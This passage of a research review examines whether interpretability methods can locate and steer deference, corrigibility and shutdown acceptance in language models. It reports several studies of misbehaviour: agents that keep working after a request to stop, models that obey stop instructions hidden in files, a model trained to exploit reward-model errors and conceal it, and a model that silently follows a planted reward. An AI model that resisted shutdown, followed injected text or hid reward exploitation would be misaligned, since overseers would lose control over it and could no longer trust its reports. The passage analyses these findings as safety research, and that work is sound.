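The researchers multiplied the strengths of the highest-scoring features by 10 to 100, rebuilt the activations, and computed a probe or difference-in-means direction from them. They then used this direction to steer the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 50 open-ended questions. A language model judged whether each answer was corrigible.

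In Llama, denoising raised the gain from steering with the probe from 6 to 20 percentage points, and the gain from difference-in-means from 28 to 30. Difference-in-means had almost no room to improve, because Llama gave the corrigible answer to 34 of the 50 questions without steering, which limited any gain to 32 points. The rise from 28 to 30 is a single answer. Gemma had much more room, with only 6 corrigible answers before steering, but no method added more than 4. The researchers also tried 35 combinations of denoising settings in Llama. The ordinary vectors had no such settings to tune, so this search could account for some of the improvement.

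The paper's sample answers show that the test requires little of a model. The question is whether the model consents to a revision that adjusts its goals and objectives. With three of the four methods, the model gave the same answer, a yes that repeated the question's wording. With the fourth, it answered yes "because a revision is the process of modifying something to make it better", which is a definition of revision and would justify any change. The paper also describes corrigibility as a willingness to be changed by the *user*, so by its standard the tutor should let the pupil change the tutor's goals.

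### Acting alone or asking the user

Tests in which models use tools come closer to measuring what models do. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The model worked through 50 short scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user.

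Yap built vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference. For each trait he used pairs of prompts written to bring out a high or a low level of it, trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features, and converted the probe's weights into a direction in the residual stream:

v = sum over features of (probe weight × the feature's direction)

The table shows the effect of adding each vector at strength 2. The figures are Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the typical spread between scenarios.

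| Vector | Whether the model asked the user anything | Number of calls to other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.94 | +1.00 |
| Tool use | −0.68 | +0.62 |
| Persistence | −1.29 | +0.25 |
| Attitude to risk | −1.29 | +0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.75 |

Every vector, including the one for deference, made the model ask less. Yap concludes that the five traits reduce to one axis, from acting alone to deferring to the user. The axis exists only in the behaviour, because the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086. Most of these cosines compare vectors from different layers and so mean little, but the vectors for tool use and risk came from the same layer and had a cosine of −0.065.

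The evidence for a single axis is weaker than the table suggests. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model asked the user nothing, so a model that breaks down and does nothing also counts as autonomous. At strength 5, the autonomy vector stopped the model from calling any tool in any scenario. The vectors for persistence and risk mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. None of the 35 steered conditions used a random vector, and none subtracted a vector to see whether the model would ask more. Asking the user a question was the model's most common action, so many kinds of disturbance might have reduced it.

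The autonomy result is more convincing. At steering strength 2, questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Nearly half of all calls were to run code, which the unsteered model never did.

The odd result for deference may come from how the trait was defined. Its prompts described following instructions literally, holding back suggestions and not challenging the user, but the test counted how many questions the assistant asked. An assistant that takes instructions literally may well do the task without asking any. Neither measure covers corrigibility, because nobody in the scenarios tried to stop the model or change its goal.

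Yap also compared adding vectors while the model read the prompt (prefill), while it generated the reply (decoding), and in both phases. Adding the autonomy vector only during decoding had no significant effect at strength 1 or 2. At strength 2, adding it only during prefill raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 1.16 per scenario, and adding it in both phases raised them to 2.10. Yap infers that the model decides whether to ask or act while it reads the prompt. Three quarters of the model's layers are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary forward instead of looking back at each earlier token. He suggests that this summary preserves the decision.

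The data don't fully support that inference. Steering in both phases worked better than steering in prefill alone, so steering during decoding seems to add to the effect once the prompt has been steered. Fifty scenarios are also too few to rule out a modest effect. Yap ran the decoding test only for autonomy and only in this model. In Llama 2, a standard transformer, Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt and still changed the answers.

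A probe's accuracy didn't predict how well its vector would steer the model. The probes for risk and tool use used the same layer and fitted their labels almost equally well, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792 respectively (1 is a perfect fit). Yet the tool-use vector led the model to replace its questions with more actions, while the risk vector only suppressed the questions.

### Choosing between STOP and KEEP

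In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) directly steered a model's choices about shutdown. The model has 0.8 billion parameters, which is very small even for this field. It read invented scenarios and chose between accepting a shutdown (STOP) and leaving the process running (KEEP). In half of the shutdown scenarios the process was the model itself, and in the other half it was another process. The model saw every scenario twice, once with each option listed first.

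Davaripour didn't compare activations from two kinds of example. He calculated how a small change in the activation at layer 10 would alter the score of KEEP minus the score of STOP, and averaged this gradient over 24 training scenarios. The procedure then had three steps:

- A classifier decided whether the prompt was about shutdown.
- If it was, and the model preferred KEEP, the procedure pushed the activation against the gradient at up to five strengths, from 1 to 20 per cent of the activation's length.
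- It kept the smallest push that changed the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from the two valid answers. If none did, it left the model alone.

Steering changed 2 of 39 eligible answers in the validation set and 2 of 84 in the held-out set. Across the whole held-out set, the share of STOP answers rose from 39.6 to 40.6 per cent. All four changes concerned the model's own shutdown, and in each case the model had already chosen STOP when the options came in the other order. Steering therefore changed only answers that depended on the order of the options, and overturned no preference for KEEP that the model held in both orders.

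Five attempts per question also give any vector several chances to succeed. Davaripour acknowledges that a fair baseline would need the same number of attempts, but the study doesn't include one. The procedure changed no answers to questions unrelated to shutdown. He stresses this result, but it is weak evidence of selectivity because the classifier wrongly flagged only 8 unrelated scenarios (16 questions) in the held-out set. At the success rate for real shutdown questions, we would expect fewer than one change among those 16.

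Even a large effect would not have answered the main question of whether the model represents anything like acceptance of shutdown. The gradient shows which change to the activation would favour one answer over the other, and such a change exists either way.

### What agents do when told to stop

An agent with an unfinished task faces a different choice from a model answering a questionnaire. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of agents working on programming and command-line tasks, then observed the next response of seven recent models. Several of these models were much larger than those in the steering experiments. The study measured only behaviour, so it provides no evidence about internal states.

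In the main test, the models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a third test, they hid a stop request inside a file or query result that the agent read while working. The correct response was to ignore it. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

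| Model | Kept working, signature check available (%) | Kept working, no signature check (%) | Obeyed a hidden request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

On the benchmarks, the models that kept working usually issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay. Multiple-choice questions about consent would miss most of this behaviour. Qwen's rate of continuing was 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 but 0.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, so a single score for willingness to stop would misdescribe it.

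The reasons models gave also varied. In 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious, and in 22.0 per cent it put the task first. Kimi received a warning about its token budget with an instruction to stop at once, and treated it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Some models carried on even after the signature check had confirmed the request. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, but doubting the sender, putting the task first and misreading the request would probably involve different internal states. A direction for saying "yes" to changes might not necessarily affect any of these states.

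Gemini nearly always stopped when it should, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 hidden requests (last column of the table). A steering vector that made Qwen equally willing to stop could make it equally easy to fool. Researchers could test this because Qwen 3.8 27B has open weights. They would add a consent vector while the model works on a task, then compare how often it stops for a signed request with how often it stops for the same words hidden in a file. A corrigibility vector should make it stop more often only for the signed request.

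## Features for the model itself and for authority

Researchers found the directions for refusal, caving and consent using examples they had already sorted into groups, so each search could find only a difference that somebody had thought of. With other methods, researchers start from the activations and name what they find afterwards. This can uncover states nobody was looking for, but the names need checking, because a feature labelled "authority" may have nothing to do with whom the chemistry tutor obeys.

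### How a feature gets its name

A person or another language model labels a sparse-autoencoder feature after reading the texts that activate it most, and at this stage the label is only a hypothesis.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether features in Claude 3 Sonnet were specific, meaning that the concept is present whenever the feature is active. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features against the feature's proposed label. Strong activations nearly always matched the label, but weak ones often didn't. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The team also tested whether features influence behaviour by clamping them, which means holding them at a fixed value while the model runs. Clamping the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

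Such checks can correct a label. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name in a program, which suggested the label "typo". But it was inactive on misspelt English prose and active on division by zero, so "error in code" fits better. When the researchers clamped the feature to a high value, the model reported an error in a correct program.

Measuring whether a feature is active on every text that contains the concept is harder. Dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. A model could also represent a speaker's rank through several features, none of which anybody would label "authority".

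### A feature labelled "authority"

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one labelled "authority" at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is one of 131,072 features in its dictionary and is active on 0.012 per cent of tokens. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the label.

The site also shows which output tokens the feature's direction promotes most. Six of the top ten are forms of "authority" or "authorities", with scores of 0.07 to 0.10. The other four score 0.07 and include a Chinese word for a company director and a fragment of "Gibraltar". At the opposite end of the scale, unrelated tokens such as "Song" score −0.07, so scores with a magnitude of 0.07 may be noise.

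This is reasonable evidence of a feature for the word. But "port authority" contains the word although nobody is obeying anyone, and "I am a metallurgist" claims authority without using it. Before calling the feature a representation of whom to obey, researchers would have to check that:

- it is active when a source has standing but the word doesn't appear;
- it is weak when "authority" is merely part of an organisation's name;
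- it becomes more active as the source's rank rises, while the claim stays the same;
- it distinguishes the system prompt from the user's message when both contain the same text (if not, the label should cover only the standing of people);
- strengthening it on one of two conflicting instructions makes the model follow that instruction, whichever it is, and strengthening a random feature doesn't;
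- removing it weakens deference to high-ranking sources but leaves the model able to follow instructions and use evidence.

A feature that passed the first four checks would show that the model represents standing, and the last two checks test whether the model uses that information.

### Early candidates in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found several sycophancy features, including one for sycophantic praise that was most active on flattery of emperors and masters. When they clamped this feature to five times its maximum activation, the model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Later work found that models represent praise and agreement separately, so this feature may have little to do with accepting "rhenium".

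To find features related to the model itself, researchers asked it about itself and discarded features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. The researchers warned that these features don't show the model has emotions or malicious goals. A model might, for instance, use a feature for emotions when it tells a user that it has none.

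Another feature, for dialogue and assistants, was active on a wide range of chat-format prompts, although the autoencoder's training text contained none. When the researchers clamped it to minus two times its maximum, the model dropped its assistant persona and answered more like a human. These demonstrations used only a handful of prompts, but they suggested that a model's usual character might have a location in activation space.

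### The Assistant Axis

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) studied "persona vectors", directions for character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that such directions can control a model's traits and that training can move a model along them, often in unexpected ways. The paper uses similar methods to map whole characters.

The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all larger than most models used in this research. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role. For every role, they averaged the activations over replies that another model judged to be in character. They then applied principal component analysis to the averages.

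The leading direction was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and analysts, reviewers and consultants at the other (in Llama, "tutor" was among the roles closest to that end). The average activation of the model playing no role was almost at the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the next nine directions. Nobody had told the analysis to look for the default assistant, so its extreme position is informative. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis at each layer as

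v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average over the fully played roles)

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When prompted to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally said Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona less effective. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time.

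A constant push could distort ordinary replies, so the researchers also tried a method that acts only when the activation has moved too far from the assistant end:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length one and τ is the lowest value allowed for h · v. If τ is 5 and h · v is 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3v and raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The best settings reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same kinds of test, so this figure may be somewhat too high.

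In these experiments the persona came from the system prompt, so a model that kept its usual identity was following the system prompt less closely. The axis therefore does not measure obedience. If the school wanted its tutor to play Marie Curie, holding the model at the assistant end of the axis could interfere with that. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the axis affects caving or trust in experts.

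### The concept of an assistant and the model's own state

A model needs a concept of an assistant to continue a story about a chatbot, but it might not use that concept when it writes its own replies. A state that represents the model itself should be present when the model writes those replies, and absent or different when it reads about another assistant. Changing that state should also change how the model describes itself.

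The dialogue feature in Claude 3 Sonnet meets only some of these conditions. Clamping it changed the model's persona, but the feature also activates on job interviews and conversations between other speakers. It may therefore represent assistants and dialogue in general, which the model also uses to produce its own character.

The Assistant Axis affects self-description more clearly, but it too seems to have originally represented a type of character. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. When completing "My job is to", the steered base models described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, more often and spiritual roles less often. Assistant training may have linked the model's self-description to an existing direction for helpful professionals.

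Movement along the axis is also hard to interpret as a change in the model's identity. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, and moved away when users discussed emotional problems or asked them about AI self-awareness. But a numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, and only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. A reply about grief might therefore lie further from the assistant end because of its subject or tone, even if the model would still say it is an AI.

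A reply's position has some predictive value. When Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next, the position of the first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. However, distance from the assistant end does not show which character has replaced the usual assistant. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

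Researchers could test whether a feature represents the model itself or assistants in general by putting the same words in the model's own turn and in a transcript attributed to another company's assistant. A feature for the model itself should differ between the two, while a feature for assistants in general should be present in both.

### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in text instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces a reconstruction ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h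 − ĥ‖².

This goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations of three of Anthropic's commercial models.

Two of their case studies concern which source a model follows. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged it to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't tell the user that the tool had disagreed. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, then relied on its own result and rejected the tool's wrong correction. An analysis of which features contributed to the answer supported this.

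In the other case, the user asked for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in these descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model at a single token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did.

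This intervention changes what the model represents about the system prompt, so it comes closer to explaining why one side wins than a direction fitted to which side won. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. The system prompt also offered a reward rather than an instruction, so the experiment doesn't test the authority of the system channel.

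### What the descriptions found in audits

The researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting these errors. With the descriptions, the auditor could succeed even without access to the training data. Sparse-autoencoder features did not reliably help.

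The descriptions gave no benefit when the auditor could search the pretraining text alone, because that text contained an invented study listing the errors. They also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. The layer mattered too, since descriptions from later in the network named individual biases but didn't mention reward models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested. These appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its replies. Making the prompts more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it, as expected if the descriptions track a real state.

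Individual descriptions are much less reliable, however, and often contain false claims about the prompt. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they were about a general theme or recurred across several tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the prompt, but they can't check claims about a model's beliefs or motives that way.

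The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain. It might also be unable to express some of the information that the activation does contain. The method takes a lot of compute because each activation requires about 500 tokens of text, so it is impractical to describe every token of a long conversation.

### Whether an influence changed the answer

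If the tutor says "rhenium" after hearing from the metallurgist, a description might mention both her opinion and the answer, but anyone can already see both in the conversation. It would be more useful to know whether the tutor would have said "tungsten" if she hadn't given her opinion.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested this with natural language autoencoders for two small open models, one Qwen and one Gemma. The main tests used survey questions with no right answer. Each model answered every question once normally and once with an influence, such as a person's stated preference or a claim that most people chose option C. A run counted as swayed if the answer changed to the suggested option. Sood then trained classifiers on the words in the autoencoders' descriptions and tested them on questions not used in training.

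The descriptions revealed the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. They also revealed which option the influence favoured, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 where Sood could measure it. They were much worse at revealing whether the influence had changed the answer. The table compares the descriptions with a classifier given only the model's answer and with a linear probe on the same activations.

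| Influence | Description | Answer alone | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| A claim about what most people chose | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The descriptions therefore added nothing to the answer. They reached 0.83 to 0.92 on a different set of questions about sycophancy, but that set contained only 32 distinct claims, and Sood considers it an easier test.

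The probe's scores don't quite support Sood's conclusion that the activations contained the missing information. Every swayed run ends with the suggested option, but so do some runs in which the model would have chosen that option anyway. A probe could score well by detecting only that the answer matches the suggestion, not that the suggestion changed it. A fairer test would compare only runs that end with the suggested option.

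To explain the gap, Sood added a sentence to each description saying that the user's opinion had, or had not, moved the model. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, so training may never have rewarded the verbalizer for including this information. Alternatively, the word-based classifier may have missed subtler statements. Sood also tried a language model as a judge, but it was unreliable. When Sood planted an unusual word in every swayed description and none of the others, the judge picked the swayed one in only 43 per cent of pairs for Qwen and 70.5 per cent for Gemma. The study is self-published and didn't cover the larger models, so its evidence is preliminary.

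### Words that a model is ready to produce

The logit lens works poorly early in the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation affects the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J:

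readout = unembedding(J h)

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared prominently in the readout just before it answered. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby one made the model say "Rugby". The researchers then split the vectors for various concepts into a part built from at most 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

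A small part of the activation carries most of what the model can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the small share of brain activity that people can describe and deliberately use. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

Another experiment matters more for deference, because it shows that a model can use information the lens doesn't reveal. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, it correctly gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. It did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next. So even if "expert" were missing from the readout after the metallurgist's message, her profession might still have affected the answer.

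Some readouts concern a source's standing or the model's own character. The lens showed signs that the model had recognised suspicious search results as a prompt injection (instructions planted in retrieved text). After assistant training, "fictional" appeared when the model played a character other than Claude, and "BUT" appeared when the researchers had begun its reply in a way that went against its preferences. The last two seem closer to representing the model itself than a general concept of an assistant does, because they concern a mismatch between the current reply and the model's usual character. However, ordinary signs of fiction in the text could also produce "fictional".

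The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network. Researchers could still use it to study the effect of rank by swapping the directions for "doctor" and "student" at the words of a medical hint, then checking whether the model follows the hint less often.

### When a model interrupts itself

Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself while researchers are steering it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated feature. In one example, Llama was explaining how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It started writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

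Another model split each reply into attempts wherever it found such a restart, and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered replies and improved in 3.8 per cent. The smaller models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in under 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart.

The researchers looked for features involved in this behaviour by comparing feature activity when prompts were paired with their own answers versus answers to other prompts. They found 26 and held them at zero during steering. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

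| Condition | Replies with a restart (%) | Replies that restarted and improved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Steering with the 26 features at zero | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Steering with an instruction to get back on topic | 31.7 | 14.8 |

Removing the 26 features cut restarts by 25 per cent and successful recoveries by 27 per cent. Removing random features with similar activity left the recovery rate at 4.2 per cent, close to its original value. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features lowered recovery by 30 to 45 per cent.

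McKenzie and colleagues don't call these features a monitoring circuit (a mechanism that detects and corrects errors), partly because the features are mixed. About half were more active on off-topic text and half on matching text, and both groups contributed to recovery. Some of the features' labels suggest the structure of a discussion rather than error detection. The researchers also haven't traced how the features connect across layers.

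Another experiment shows that reading off-topic text can be enough to make a model restart, without it detecting the steering. The researchers gave the unsteered model the start of the off-topic replies and let it continue them. It restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in the matching comparison, and about 95 per cent of its restarts succeeded.

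The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The steered model's text scored an average of 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of similar length, and 54.5 when the model had restarted on its own. On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or the model's own correction could be more useful to continue from than the on-topic passage.

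Llama restarts without being told that it has gone off topic, so these restarts are not acceptance of correction and don't show whether it would yield to a user who objected. They do complicate using steering to make a model safer, because a model that recovers from unwanted steering may also recover from helpful steering.

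## Why reading a signal does not locate its cause

A direction that reads a model's state accurately can be a poor tool for changing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe that best predicted whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but steering with it barely changed which one the model followed. Part of the explanation is geometric and applies to any concept. Deference adds its own difficulty, because the same change of answer can be right or wrong depending on the conversation.

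### Two directions from the same data

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y, and a researcher wants to detect whether a prompt contains an expert's claim. When it does, x is higher by 1 on average and y by 0.2, so the difference-in-means direction is D = (1, 0.2). Both numbers also vary among prompts of the same kind. The variance of x is 1 and that of y is 0.01, which makes y much steadier. The within-class covariance, S, is a matrix that records this variation. If x and y vary independently, it is

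S = diag(1, 0.01)

A good probe should rely more on the number that varies less. The corrected direction, S⁻¹D, divides each number's difference by the variance of that number, which gives (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20). Its cosine similarity with D is only about 0.24.

To see how well a direction w separates the two kinds of prompt, we can divide the gap between their average scores by the standard deviation of the scores within each kind:

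separation = (w · D) / √(wᵀSw)

This gives 1.04 standard deviations for D and 2.24 for the corrected direction. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.94.

The corrected direction may still steer badly. A push of length 1 raises x by 0.98 and y by 0.20 along D, but raises x by 0.05 and y by 1.00 along the corrected direction. If whether the model follows the expert depends on x, the corrected direction has about a twentieth of D's effect. It also moves y by ten standard deviations, to values the model would hardly ever produce. If following the expert depends on y instead, the corrected direction steers better than D. We can't tell from D or S which of the two numbers the model uses.

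A probe may even give weight to something unrelated to the concept. Suppose x reflects both the expert's claim and the length of the prompt, while y reflects only the length. The average of y is then the same with and without an expert, so D is (1, 0). If both variances are 1 and the correlation between x and y is 0.9, the corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). The probe subtracts y to cancel the effect of length on x, which raises the separation from 1 to 2.29. Steering with this probe would needlessly push down the model's representation of length.

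Good probes for the same signal can also find different directions. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and researchers often have fewer training examples than that. Many directions then separate the examples perfectly, some only by accident, like the direction for caving that failed on new questions. Directions that work on new data can differ too, because the same information may be present in several parts of the activation, and the training method determines which part a probe uses.

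### From the best probe to the best push

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested what happens between the two directions. They constructed a series

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹D

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the corrected one, and a large λ gives one close to D. In the two-number example, λ = 0.09 gives (0.92, 2), which lies between them. The researchers measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per number.

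They tested 13 values of λ, and D itself, on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. A stronger push increases all of its effects, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount.

For both concepts in all three models, probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for D. Steering was strongest with directions much closer to D, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. On truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 per cent of D's steering effect. On sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as D, but directions with larger λ did better still. Across ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to D as the best probe in 59 of 60 cases.

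They could largely predict these results without steering in the other directions. If only the part of a push that lies along D affects behaviour, then

effect of w / effect of D = (strength of w / strength of D) × cos(w, D)

where each strength is the one that produces the permitted disturbance. The cosines were 0.25 to 0.46 at the probe end of the series, and the limit on disturbance allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along D. The table compares predicted and measured effects, with D's effect set to 1.

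| Concept and model | λ = τ, predicted | λ = τ, measured | λ = 100τ, predicted | λ = 100τ, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

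The correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.91 to 1.00 across the series, partly because both curves equal 1 at D by definition and mostly rise towards it. Comparing individual values is a stricter test. The predicted values were close to the measured ones for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, but too low everywhere in Gemma and for sentiment in all three models. Parts of a push perpendicular to D must therefore also affect behaviour.

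The results also depended on the exact wording of the texts. In the main experiment, the texts used for probing differed somewhat from the prompts used for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker made them match, the best directions for steering were still closer to D than the best directions for probing. But on truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ now steered 1.3 times as strongly as D, mainly because D had become weaker. So a researcher can't assume that D is the better choice without testing it.

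Probes also transferred between models better than steering directions did, in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on neutral text, then used it to transfer both. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance AUROC, while the transferred steering directions had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own. The comparisons all involve the same three models, and some of the loss may come from errors in the map. Still, a probe for deference that works in several models would be weak evidence that those models defer by the same mechanism.

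### When no direction steers

Choosing D over a probe won't always help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that a model's reasoning is on the right track. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle from the television game Countdown. The model has to reach a target from six numbers using basic arithmetic. It writes out each step and can go back to an earlier one.

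If the target is 425, for example, multiplying 10 by 50 is a good start because subtracting 75 then gives the answer. Multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, and the model has to backtrack. A program can check exactly whether the target is still reachable after each step, so the researchers could label steps as good or bad without relying on the model's behaviour.

Early in the model's working, probes could already predict well above chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. The late scores are less surprising, since by then the model has written most of its solution. The researchers then steered the model with probe directions, differences in means, and a vector trained directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, position and strength, but none of the directions reliably helped. In the main tests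 on attention heads, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers, but difference-in-means also made 4 correct answers wrong, and the trained vector made 3 wrong. Steering at more positions changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

One possible reason is that each puzzle needs a different next step, and a single fixed vector can't supply them all. The signal may also record how the search is going without guiding it, in which case changing the signal wouldn't improve the search. Similarly, a signal that predicts when a model will give in could be a by-product of whatever makes it give in. However, the model tested here was tiny, and 256 problems are too few to rule out a small benefit.

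### Detection and steering across many concepts

Wu and colleagues' comparison of 500 concepts shows that this gap is common. They scored each steered reply from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any one of them, for example by ignoring the instruction, gets 0 overall even if it clearly expresses the concept.

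| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |
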